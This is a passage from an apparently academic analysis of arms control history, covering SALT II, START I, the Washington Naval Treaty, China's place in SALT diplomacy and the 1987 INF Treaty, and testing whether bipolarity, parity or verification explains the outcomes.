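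### SALT II and the 1983 walkout

SALT II is evidence against the view that equal arsenals and satellites were enough for arms control to succeed. The treaty, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, kept the Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side and required it to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The two governments also exchanged figures for their forces, 2,283 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union.

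Satellites cannot see inside a missile, so the negotiators agreed that if a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type would count as carrying a MIRVed missile, whatever was actually on it. Some senators still doubted that the United States could monitor the treaty, particularly after the Iranian revolution, when it lost listening posts that had tracked Soviet missile tests. The word "mostly" in the table reflects these doubts.

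Opposition to SALT II in the Senate was already strong when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone debate on the treaty, and it never voted on it. The superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces and fairly good means of verifying compliance, but political support for the treaty disappeared.

SALT II was never ratified, but both governments said they would broadly respect its terms, and the United States did not abandon them until 1986. The Soviet Union, however, never made the required cut to 2,250 delivery vehicles. The treaty was less successful than SALT I, but it achieved more than having no agreement would have, because it influenced both forces for seven years.

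The Soviet delegation left the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, an outcome that is easier to code as a failure than to explain. Coe and Vaynman emphasise that inspectors would have exposed too many secrets, but the immediate trigger was the arrival of new American missiles in Western Europe, which Moscow had been trying to prevent. Both obstacles were real, and we can't tell from this case whether removing one would have been enough for an agreement.

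The political push is also difficult to judge, because a government can want negotiations without wanting an agreement. George Perkovich, an American nuclear policy scholar, notes that hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear to pursue arms control before Congress will pay for new weapons. His example in *Promoting Dialogue on Arms Control and Disarmament* is a 1983 presidential commission on strategic forces, one of whose members described arms control as a condition of congressional support for the American build-up.

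### START I

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the START talks in 1982 and signed the treaty in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, counted by agreed rules, and allowed many on-site inspections. Perkovich notes that these were the first negotiated cuts in strategic weapons.

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991, Germany had reunited, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, and the Soviet Union had five months left. If the world was already unipolar, START I, like New START, did not need two great powers. However, Moscow's nuclear arsenal was still comparable to Washington's, so there was nuclear parity whether the world was bipolar or unipolar.

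START I entered into force in 1994 with five parties, because Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all inherited Soviet strategic weapons. The three additional parties might have made the limits unworkable if Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had not agreed to give up the weapons on their territory. A treaty can accommodate extra parties more easily when they are willing to have no arsenal.

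Domestic change in Moscow was an important part of the background, but it may have helped by making Soviet intentions harder to judge rather than by producing friendlier leaders. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval creates this kind of uncertainty about a rival. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. If upheaval lowers that to about 50 percent, an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with intensive monitoring in case the rival does cheat. START I fits this argument well, since it included many inspections and the Soviet Union was collapsing. On this account, leaders can push hard for a treaty without trust or public enthusiasm.

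### The five-power naval treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty is the clearest case of great powers limiting their main weapons when the world was not bipolar. In a history of the interwar conferences, the U.S. Naval Institute counts five great powers in 1921: the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. All five signed the treaty on 6 February 1922.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited replacement tonnage for capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924), a ratio of 5:5:3 among the three largest navies. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five powers agreed not to start building any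 for ten years, apart from specified exceptions.

The treaty froze American, British and Japanese bases on specified Pacific islands, which helped Japan accept fewer ships. Japanese naval strategists had doubted that 60 percent of the American tonnage would be enough for a battle. The freeze improved their odds because an American fleet crossing the Pacific would arrive weaker, with nowhere nearby to resupply.

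*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that the three main naval powers agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships. It attributes the agreement to domestic pressure to save money and to American strength. British output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, and leaders in London and Tokyo expected to lose a building race. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese navy, was sure that Japan could not keep up. So the arsenals did not have to be equal, although the prospect of American superiority may have served the same purpose as equality by giving the weaker navies a reason to settle.

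The treaty required each party to tell the others when it authorised, began and completed a replacement ship, and to give the ship's dimensions, so Coe and Vaynman's claim that it had no provision for cooperative monitoring is slightly too strong. Their broader point still holds, because no party had to admit inspectors.

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to fix this, largely because the British and American delegations could not agree. A 1930 treaty did set limits, but by then France and Italy had effectively dropped out of efforts to extend the system. France had declared in 1923 that the Washington ratios did not reflect the relative importance of the five countries' maritime interests. This fits Waltz's view that more parties make bargaining harder, though the dispute at Geneva was mostly between two of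 them.

Japan came to demand naval parity with the United States and Britain and threatened to abandon the treaties if they refused. It formally renounced the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Its delegates left the talks in London in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year. The same three navies had reached agreement in 1922 and 1930, so the collapse had little to do with a new naval power. Japanese opponents of the treaties had become stronger. The economic argument had also reversed, because governments in the 1920s hoped to restore prosperity by cutting military spending, whereas in the 1930s building ships helped revive the economy.

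The treaty was an agreement among potential enemies, though their hostility was milder than in the Cold War. A defender of bipolarity could reasonably object that the five signatories had all been on the winning side in the First World War, so they were not comparable to Washington and Moscow in 1972. But Japanese and American officers were already planning to fight each other, and Harding was prepared to threaten the other naval powers with an arms race if they refused his terms.

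### One great power, and a pair of neighbours

In 2010, when the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, the Russian economy was about a tenth the size of the American one. By Waltz's standard there was one great power. But their nuclear arsenals were still comparable and much larger than any other country's, and the two governments had decades of experience checking them.

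If we count nuclear arsenals instead of overall power, 2010 becomes a two-power case and is no longer a counterexample to the bipolarity argument. But 1946 becomes a one-power case, and much of the 1950s becomes doubtful. Counting arsenals also changes the argument from a theory about the structure of world politics to a claim that two comparable arsenals are easier to limit, which is close to the explanation based on parity.

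India and Pakistan seem to offer a small-scale test of bipolarity. They have fought several wars, both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and their arsenals are of similar size. They have agreed on risk-reduction measures but no caps on warheads or missiles. These measures include a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, with a yearly exchange of facility lists, and a 2005 agreement to give notice of ballistic missile tests. After the 1998 tests, Pakistan proposed a wider arrangement covering missiles and conventional forces, but India declined.

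India also has to consider China, whose arsenal is larger than its own. Perkovich treats the South Asian competition as also involving the United States and China. A cap that kept India level with Pakistan could leave it further behind China. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons partly to offset India's larger conventional forces. So a defender of Waltz can deny that India and Pakistan were ever a two-power system.

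The other explanations account for the failure just as easily, so the case does little to help us choose among them. Both countries have mobile missiles that are hard to count, neither has let the other's inspectors into its weapons sites, and leaders in both risk a backlash if they appear to concede anything to the other.

### What nine cases can show

The Cold War failures show that having two dominant powers does not guarantee arms limits. The Washington treaty also shows that limits are possible with more than two. The signatories' friendliness and the ease of counting battleships made that treaty easier to reach, but it was still an agreement among several powers.

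The interwar failure to limit armies and aircraft is better evidence about verification, because about as many powers were involved as for battleships but the ability to check compliance was very different. Every case in the table that produced binding limits also had a means of checking that the parties accepted. But a government that badly wants a treaty will tolerate inspectors it would otherwise refuse, so the verification column partly depends on the column beside it.

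A simple count of successes would be misleading because the result depends heavily on how a single case is classified. If SALT II counts as a failure, START I as a two-power case and South Asia as outside the two-great-power group, two of the six attempts with two great powers produced limits in force, compared with two of the three others. If the number of powers made no difference and the nine cases were independent, the other group would do at least this well by chance about 40 percent of the time. START I's classification is debatable, and moving it to the other group changes the success rates to one in five for two great powers and three in four for the others, which lowers that probability to about 17 percent. Even this larger gap is weak evidence.

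The cases are also not independent. SALT I led to SALT II, whose rules influenced START I, whose inspections influenced New START. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated all four, so they are closer to one long case than to four. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including imposed settlements and demilitarised zones. Nine famous episodes are a small, unrepresentative sample of these, and they leave out rivals who never opened talks.

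The narrower claim that limits on nuclear arsenals need two parties is still untested. Perkovich points out that only the United States and Russia, among the nine countries with nuclear weapons, have ever negotiated limits on or reductions in their own arsenals. We would expect this if two-party talks were necessary, but also if the requirement were rough parity, since no third country had an arsenal near the size of theirs when those treaties were signed.

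## China in American and Soviet calculations during SALT and the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union both had China in mind when they signed the 1972 agreements. China had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, its soldiers had fought Soviet border guards in 1969, and Nixon went to Beijing three months before he went to Moscow. If China was too weak to affect the bargain, SALT supports the view that two powers can agree because no other power matters. If Moscow signed partly because it feared China, or feared an American friendship with China, then a third power helped bring about the agreements, which Waltz's argument gives no reason to expect.

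### A small arsenal and a thin shield

The United States raised China's nuclear programme with the Soviet Union before China had a bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Johnson's advisers sounded out Dobrynin in September 1964, also without success. China carried out its first nuclear test on 16 October.

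China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Three months later McNamara announced Sentinel, a limited ABM system meant to defend against China. He expected China to have its first ICBMs in the early 1970s and a modest force by the middle of the decade. He said that a Chinese attack on the United States would be suicidal, but that Chinese leaders might miscalculate, and that a light system costing about $5 billion would guard against that.

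A light defence can make sense against a small force but be nearly useless against a large one. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying a warhead, and that their failures are independent. If an attacker sends 20 warheads, the defender can fire five interceptors at each and have about a 95 percent chance of stopping them all. If the attacker sends 1,000, the defender stops about 70 and about 930 arrive. Decoys would make both results worse for the defender, but the defence would still work much better against the small force.

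Soviet planners still had reason to worry, because a country that has built radars and factories for a thin system can expand it. McNamara warned that there would be pressure to do so. Many historians doubt that China was the main reason for Sentinel. Johnson faced an election in 1968 and Republican complaints that he had left the country undefended, and a defense against China let him answer them without contradicting McNamara's case against building one to stop a Soviet attack.

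In March 1969, Nixon replaced the Sentinel missile defence system with Safeguard. Its priority was protecting American missile silos from a Soviet attack, but he kept defence against China and accidental launches among its purposes. In January 1970, *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD* (Spiers, 1970), a State Department briefing paper, reported that the Pentagon was justifying the full 12-site system partly by the ICBMs it expected China to build.

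Two years later the administration gave up the nationwide defence. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* of May 1972 still listed protection against small attacks as a benefit of the site that the ABM Treaty allowed around Washington, but the United States never built it. China did not test an ICBM over its full range until 1980, so the United States gave up its defence against Chinese missiles years before any could reach most of the country. US officials may have decided that they could deter China as they deterred the Soviet Union, or they may never have given the Chinese threat much weight.

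### What Moscow asked for in 1970

China was a more immediate problem for the Soviet Union than for the United States. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border, and they fought again in Central Asia that August. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese negotiators began border talks in Beijing in October, four weeks before SALT opened in Helsinki.

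Soviet negotiators brought this problem into SALT as the question of "provocative attack", meaning an attack by a third country that might set off a war between the superpowers. If a missile launched from a submarine destroyed Leningrad, for example, Soviet leaders might not know who had fired it and might retaliate against the United States. Smith's telegram of 30 April 1970, quoted in the editors' notes to his *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), reports that Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, wanted measures against accidental and unauthorised launches and measures to reduce the chance that a third party could start a war. His only concrete example was a geographic limit on patrols by missile submarines. Such a limit might have made the source of a missile easier to identify. It would also have kept American submarines further from Soviet targets, but it would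 not have restricted China, which had no missile submarines.

Dobrynin and Kissinger discussed the idea on the presidential yacht on the evening of 10 June. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII* includes Kissinger's record. Kissinger wanted a ceiling on offensive weapons together with a limit on defences. Dobrynin said that Moscow would probably prefer a limit on ABM systems plus a general agreement about protection against provocative attacks, which he explained as attacks by third countries. Kissinger replied that this was "almost certainly unacceptable".

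Dobrynin's phrase could mean that each side would keep its own light defence against countries such as China, or that the two would promise to help each other. Kissinger's covering memorandum to Nixon on 15 June gave only the first meaning. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, it said that Moscow's idea of a limited agreement was to keep ABM systems only for "defense against third country attacks". Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote beside it, "very significant! China. Phase II".

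"Phase II" probably refers to the second phase of Safeguard, which the administration was then asking Congress to fund. At a January press conference Nixon had defended the expansion partly as protection against China. If Moscow accepted defences against third countries, he could argue that part of Safeguard could be kept under an arms agreement. So Nixon saw at once that Moscow was talking about China, but the note does not show that he was considering an alliance against it.

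The Soviet delegation went further in early July, when Semenov handed Gerard Smith a note at a concert in Vienna. In his memoirs, Kissinger described the note as a plan for joint action. If the two governments learned that a third country was planning a provocative attack, they would act together to prevent it, and if they learned too late, they would punish the attacker together.

On 9 July, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger told Dobrynin that the note seemed almost to suggest "a form of alliance" against countries that had committed provocative acts. He did not name China, but there was no other plausible target. Britain and France, the only other countries that had openly tested their own nuclear weapons, were American allies. The China entry in the State Department's *Index* to its volume on SALT also lists three of the American staff memoranda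 on provocative attacks.

Dobrynin backed away from the wording. He said the delegation in Vienna had written it, he had feared people would read too much into it, and Moscow would not insist on it. But in the same conversation he called an agreement on provocative attack the major political point for the Soviet Union. A written Soviet message he had sent Kissinger a few days earlier mentioned only accidental and "unsanctioned" use of nuclear weapons, and did not mention third countries. Moscow seems to have wanted to test the idea without formally proposing it, perhaps because a leak would have damaged its talks with Beijing.

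Kissinger rejected the idea as a subject for SALT but did not rule it out entirely. He thought technical arrangements for warning each other about accidents would cause no great difficulty. Political cooperation, he said, would be a major change in postwar international relations and should be discussed at a higher level. He then tried to interest Dobrynin in a summit that year, but Dobrynin changed the subject to the Middle East.

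According to the index, American officials were still discussing provocative attacks at the next round in Helsinki, and Kissinger and Dobrynin returned to the subject around the turn of 1971. The accidental-war agreement the two governments signed in September 1971 kept only the technical part. Each side promised to tell the other about accidental launches and unidentified objects on its warning radars, but neither promised to help against a third country.

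Only the Soviet side of this episode fits Bull and Cameron's joint-dominance argument. In 1963 and 1964 Washington wanted Moscow as a partner against China's bomb, but Moscow was not interested. By 1970 Moscow wanted a partner against China, but Washington hoped for better relations with Beijing. A shared rival leads to cooperation only if both governments see it as a threat at the same time.

### The five-power proposal and Kissinger's trip to Beijing

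On 15 June 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a conference of the five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to discuss nuclear disarmament. France was willing to attend, but China refused at the end of July. It said it would never join disarmament talks that nuclear powers held behind the backs of other countries. It wanted a conference of all countries to ban nuclear weapons completely, and said the nuclear powers should promise in the meantime not to use them first.

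The Soviet proposal for a conference that included China is weak evidence that Moscow thought it needed China's consent. Nixon and the Soviet leaders had announced the framework for a two-party agreement less than four weeks earlier, and Moscow did not make that agreement depend on the conference. If China accepted, it would have to discuss its nuclear arsenal while that arsenal was still tiny, and if it refused, Moscow could blame it for obstructing disarmament. China's refusal had little effect on the SALT negotiations, which continued.

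By the time China replied, its position had changed. Kissinger had secretly visited Beijing from 9 to 11 July, and on 15 July Nixon announced that he would go there himself. Kissinger had lunch with Dobrynin four days later, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes the ambassador as "totally insecure" for the first time in Kissinger's experience. Two weeks before the lunch, Moscow had answered an American invitation to a summit by suggesting November or December, which Dobrynin knew was inconvenient. Now he asked whether Nixon could come to Moscow before going to Beijing. Kissinger said Beijing would have to come first, but agreed that evening that the two governments could announce a Moscow summit before Nixon went to China.

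Washington was a rival of both Moscow and Beijing, but it had just become the only one of the three that could talk seriously to both of the others, which is what people usually mean by triangular diplomacy. Moscow and Beijing were close to being enemies, so neither could respond to a disappointing American offer by turning to the other. If arms talks failed, Moscow would face both an American build-up and a greater risk of American help for China. Triangular diplomacy therefore made failure worse for Moscow, even if Washington never threatened to help China.

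Kissinger was careful not to make the threat openly. He told Dobrynin that the United States could do nothing to help China against the Soviet Union, and that the Soviet Union was a world power while China mattered mainly in Asia. That is close to saying the world was still bipolar, though Kissinger had an obvious reason to say it to a worried Soviet ambassador. He also offered to conclude the accidental war treaty separately "in order to mark some progress". The opening to China therefore probably helped produce one Soviet–American agreement quite directly, but that agreement reduced the risk of war rather than limiting weapons.

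### The agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War

Moscow kept looking for a partnership after SALT I, and in 1973 the two governments signed a declaration that began as a Soviet draft. The CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) is a declassified record of a secret White House meeting on 15 May 1973, at which Kissinger gave Chinese diplomats both the Soviet draft and the version that he had negotiated at Zavidovo, the Soviet leaders' hunting lodge. The changes show what Washington was trying to avoid:

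| | Soviet draft | Revised draft, May 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the danger of nuclear war | An obligation | An objective of policy |
| Nuclear war the parties would try to exclude | Between the two of them | Also between either of them and a third country |
| Disputes between other countries that require consultation | Any that risk nuclear conflict | Only those that risk a nuclear war involving one of the two |
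| Other commitments left untouched | Treaties and agreements | Also "other appropriate instruments" |

The Soviet draft would have let Moscow claim to be at peace with Washington while leaving open that it might use nuclear weapons against China. It would also have given the two powers a reason to consult about nuclear dangers between any other countries, as if they were jointly in charge. Under the revision, a Soviet nuclear threat against China would trigger consultation with Washington, and the phrase "other appropriate instruments" could cover the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué. Kissinger told the Chinese that a Soviet attack without consultation would give the United States a legal basis for acting with China.

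Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War on 22 June 1973. It capped no weapons and had no means of enforcement. Chinese leaders disliked it despite Kissinger's changes, because it still looked to them like two superpowers making rules for everyone.

Kissinger also described a hunting trip on which Brezhnev told him that the United States and the Soviet Union had a joint duty to prevent China from becoming a big nuclear power. Kissinger said he had recognised no such duty, and that Dobrynin later told him Brezhnev had been serious. He added that Gromyko had complained during the negotiations that the Americans were acting as "the lawyer for China". Kissinger wanted Beijing to trust him, so he had a reason to make Moscow sound hostile and himself sound loyal. But Brezhnev's remark is consistent with the Soviet proposals of 1970, which are documented in records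 that Kissinger did not write for a Chinese audience.

At the same meeting, Kissinger's aide Lord confirmed that the Chinese, who were not part of the talks, already had the latest Soviet proposal for the next stage of SALT. Kissinger promised to give them the American proposal within a week.

### Did China push Moscow to sign?

If fear of China drove Soviet decisions on SALT, Moscow should have become more willing to negotiate when relations with China got worse, or when China and the United States drew closer. The order of events gives this some support:

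| Date | China | Soviet–American talks |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 1969 | Border talks with Moscow begin | SALT opens |
| April 1970 | Launches its first satellite | Semenov raises attacks by third parties |
| April 1971 | Invites an American table tennis team | Moscow accepts the American outline for SALT |
| July 1971 | Invites Nixon | Moscow asks to hold a summit first |
| October 1971 | Receives Kissinger again | The two governments announce a Moscow summit |
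| February–April 1972 | Receives Nixon | Brezhnev agrees to limit submarine missiles |

Several of these matches are weak. In the summer of 1968, before the border fighting, Moscow had agreed to arms talks, which would have begun that autumn if the Soviet Union had not invaded Czechoslovakia. Moscow accepted the American outline in the same month as the table tennis visit, but also just after the party congress that strengthened Brezhnev. The May 1971 framework came before Kissinger's trip to Beijing. The effect on the summit is much clearer, because Moscow had been putting Nixon off and changed its attitude within days of his announcement.

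Brezhnev also had China in mind as the summit approached. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) quotes him telling Kissinger that cancelling it "would only help China." On 8 May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which embarrassed Moscow as North Vietnam's main supplier, but Brezhnev went ahead with the summit. China was not his only reason. The West German parliament was about to vote on treaties that accepted the postwar borders in Eastern Europe, and a crisis with Washington might have led it to reject them.

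The American record may exaggerate how worried Moscow was, because Kissinger wrote much of it and had an interest in showing that his China policy was working. But Dobrynin's records, as the National Security Archive reports, show that he feared Washington and Beijing would use their relationship to pressure Moscow. He also wrote in his memoirs that the Americans and Chinese had outplayed the Soviet leadership. Some American officials thought other pressures mattered more. When the National Security Council discussed Soviet policy in the Middle East on 10 June 1970, Secretary of State William Rogers mentioned Soviet worries about China. Joseph Sisco, an assistant secretary, agreed but put more weight on whether Moscow believed Washington was willing to confront it.

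The terms of SALT I show little sign that fear of China made Moscow more generous. The limits on submarine missiles that Moscow accepted in April 1972 allowed it to keep building for years, and it kept its lead in launchers and still insisted on equal ABM sites.

Soviet leaders seem to have feared China without becoming any more relaxed about the United States, which fits poorly with the idea that a third power makes relative gains less important. In the example with three rivals, each government worries less about what any one of them gains. But in June 1970, a year after the fighting on the Ussuri, Dobrynin objected to an American plan that allowed the United States 500 bombers and the Soviet Union 250. He mentioned that some Soviet scientists thought such differences no longer mattered, but said it would be very hard to justify inferiority in any category at home.

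China probably affected the timing of the Moscow summit between Nixon and Brezhnev more than the terms of the agreements they signed there. The timing still mattered, because a fixed date gave both leaders a deadline, and they settled the last terms of the Interim Agreement at the summit.

### Why both readings can be partly right

China could affect the talks from outside because its large army, long border with the Soviet Union and new access to Washington could worry Moscow. But it had too few missiles to upset a ceiling on launchers. Outside estimates put its arsenal in 1972 at between 100 and 150 warheads, a tiny fraction of either superpower's. China had no ICBMs, so neither superpower needed to match a Chinese build-up before the freeze expired in 1977.

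SALT therefore supports the claim that two governments can limit their weapons when every other arsenal is small, even if another country matters politically. A third power can make agreement between the other two more attractive, provided it is hostile to one of them and they do not need its signature.

The same point about numbers applies to British and French forces, though their political position differed from China's. Moscow wanted to count them on the American side because they belonged to American allies. The Soviet Union claimed a right to extra submarines if Britain and France built more, and Semenov gave the limits in a statement on 17 May 1972. He said the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers during the freeze, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France.

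The two sides signed the agreement without Washington accepting the claim, because the disagreement had little practical effect. The 144 allied launchers were about 6 percent of the Soviet Union's permitted total, and Britain and France were unlikely to add many more within five years. If they had been planning to build 1,000, Moscow could hardly have signed a freeze that ignored them, and Washington would have had to bring its allies into the talks or give up the ceiling.

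## The 1987 INF Treaty: Gorbachev's new thinking or Soviet decline

The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983. Four years later, Moscow signed a treaty under which it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In both years the same two superpowers faced each other with roughly equal nuclear arsenals overall, so neither bipolarity nor parity can explain why the Soviet Union accepted terms in 1987 that it had rejected in 1983, and also made further concessions.

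Most scholars explain the treaty by looking at why Soviet policy changed. Some credit the ideas of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, and of the people around him. Others think the Soviet economy could no longer sustain the rivalry, so almost any leader would have had to settle. Another common view is that the Soviet Union gave way because NATO deployed its own missiles.

### From the SS-20 to the walkout

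In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. West European governments wondered whether an American president would risk American cities to answer an attack on Western Europe alone. Soviet leaders seem to have given this reaction little thought. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite Vitaly Kataev, a party official who dealt with the defence industry. He said that a handful of senior defence officials made the decision to deploy without expert advice, under heavy pressure from missile designers and factories.

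NATO answered in December 1979 with the "dual-track" decision. It would deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and meanwhile offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The offer was partly for Western voters. Cameron reports that American officials wanted to keep political controversy to a minimum.

In November 1981 Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range, in Asia as well as in Europe. Moscow would have had to destroy hundreds of missiles in exchange for missiles NATO had not yet deployed, and it refused.

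Moscow also insisted on counting British and French missiles. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, who had just succeeded Brezhnev, offered to keep only as many medium-range missiles in Europe as Britain and France had between them, about 162, if the United States deployed none. Soviet planners considered any missile that could hit Minsk a threat, whoever owned it. Washington replied that it could not negotiate about other countries' independent forces. It also did not want to concede that the Soviet Union was entitled to match all the Western nuclear powers combined. When the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, the Soviet delegation left the talks.

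### The demands Moscow dropped

Gorbachev reopened the question in January 1986 with a three-stage plan to abolish nuclear weapons. The first stage would halve strategic forces and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would have no obligations until the second stage, when they would freeze their arsenals.

The plan came from the Soviet General Staff, under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, not from Gorbachev's reformist advisers. According to Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. A Soviet general later recalled Akhromeyev reasoning that if the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its advantage in conventional forces. Reagan took the plan seriously, but his allies and much of his government opposed it, and his reply in February dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

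Over the next year and a half, Moscow gave up one position after another:

| Soviet position | What Moscow accepted instead | When |
|---|---|---|
| Count British and French missiles | Leave them out | October 1986 |
| Settle INF only together with strategic weapons and missile defence | A separate INF treaty | February 1987 |
| Keep the Oka, a new shorter-range missile | Destroy all 239 | April 1987 |
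| Keep some medium-range missiles in Asia | Keep none anywhere | July 1987 |

At his Reykjavik summit with Reagan, Gorbachev made the first concession and agreed to deep cuts in the missiles based in Asia. He made both conditional on limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

In February 1987 the Politburo "untied the package", as Soviet officials put it, so that an INF treaty no longer had to wait for a deal on missile defence. On 14 April Gorbachev met George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, in Moscow. He agreed to Shultz's request that the treaty cover shorter-range missiles, including the Oka, which the Soviet side said could fly only 400 kilometres. The National Security Archive (2019), which has published summaries of the Soviet and American records, finds that Gorbachev also agreed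 there to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Asia, but that Shultz did not seem to grasp the offer, probably because his instructions did not cover it.

Two days later Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, complained to the Politburo that the Americans wanted to keep 100 missiles and opposed eliminating them worldwide. Reagan had proposed worldwide elimination in 1981, and now the Soviets were demanding it. In June NATO endorsed eliminating shorter-range missiles, and on 23 July Moscow formally announced that it would give up its missiles in Asia too.

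The SS-20s in Asia could reach China and Japan, so they had a use unrelated to NATO, yet Moscow gave them up without asking Beijing for anything in return. They were also mobile, and Moscow could have sent them west in a crisis, so Washington and its allies had good reason to want them gone. A total ban was also easier to verify than a small permitted force, because any missile an inspector found would be a violation.

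### The case for new thinking

Gorbachev's new thinking held that a country could not make itself secure by making its rival insecure, and that nobody could win an arms race. If that is right, having more missiles than the other side is worth little, and a few hundred extra may do harm by provoking a response. The SS-20, for example, had led NATO to deploy the Pershing II, which Gorbachev called "a gun pressed to our temple".

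Scholars have traced these ideas to several sources. Thomas Risse-Kappen's essay *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1995) points to contacts among American arms controllers, West European peace researchers and social democrats, and Soviet policy institutes. He argues that the centralised Soviet state kept such ideas out of policy until a leader wanted them, then adopted them quickly. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) emphasises scientists and doctors who had met across the Iron Curtain for decades. Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) looks further back, to Soviet intellectuals who came to think after Stalin's death that their country belonged with the West. The state of the economy only partly explains this change in what they wanted their country to be.

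The scientists' influence is easiest to see on missile defence. Gorbachev had feared that SDI could become a weapon for striking first from space, and this fear held up the INF talks. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who did not believe the system would work, helped to calm him. Gorbachev told the Politburo in March 1986 to stop being afraid of SDI, but he took almost a year to do so himself. In early 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from exile, argued at a Moscow forum for a separate INF deal. The journalist Frances FitzGerald gives his speech much of the credit for Gorbachev's decision to seek one, but the internal records suggest that other people influenced it more.

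Gorbachev also learned from politicians who did not share his outlook. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told him in March 1987 that West Europeans felt threatened by Soviet forces, especially when they remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He mentioned this repeatedly in later Politburo discussions, which suggests that he saw the military balance as more than a matter of numbers.

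Some of the rethinking began in the army, long before Gorbachev took power. Soviet war plans assumed that troops would advance through Europe at 150 kilometres a day. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Officers could not say openly that such a war was unwinnable, because party doctrine required victory. These findings help explain why some generals were willing to remove nuclear weapons from Europe, a step they could support without trusting the United States.

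### The case for decline

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) make the best-known challenge to these accounts in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. They argue that economic pressure on Moscow was much heavier than earlier scholars had realised, and that new ideas were largely a response to it. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and got markedly worse in the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, according to CIA estimates that probably overstate Soviet performance. Defence took 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were also becoming harder to afford.

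The Soviet Union was also falling behind in the technology that future weapons would need. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, compared with nearly 8.7 million in the United States. Western companies were spreading the cost of research across borders through joint ventures and foreign investment, and Moscow had shut itself out of this. To get Western technology, it had to persuade Western governments to relax their trade restrictions, which required a less threatening foreign policy.

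Brooks and Wohlforth think bipolarity made Soviet decline more painful. When Britain declined before 1914, it could hope that its rivals would use up their gains competing with one another. The obvious country for Moscow to compare itself with was the United States, which had most of the world's advanced economies on its side. Any ground Moscow lost was a gain for the United States or its allies.

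Akhromeyev linked the treaty to the economy. Shultz recalled that at the Washington summit in December 1987, the marshal told him that the Soviet Union was in trouble and had therefore made "such a lopsided deal on INF". Akhromeyev did not share Gorbachev's new thinking. He killed himself after the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, and wrote in a note that everything he had worked for had been destroyed.

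English replied in 2002 that decline had made change necessary but had not determined what the change would be. Both sides accept that the economy and ideas mattered, but they disagree about how many realistic choices the economy left. If it left only one, it makes little difference who was in charge, but if it left several, we need to know why Moscow chose this one.

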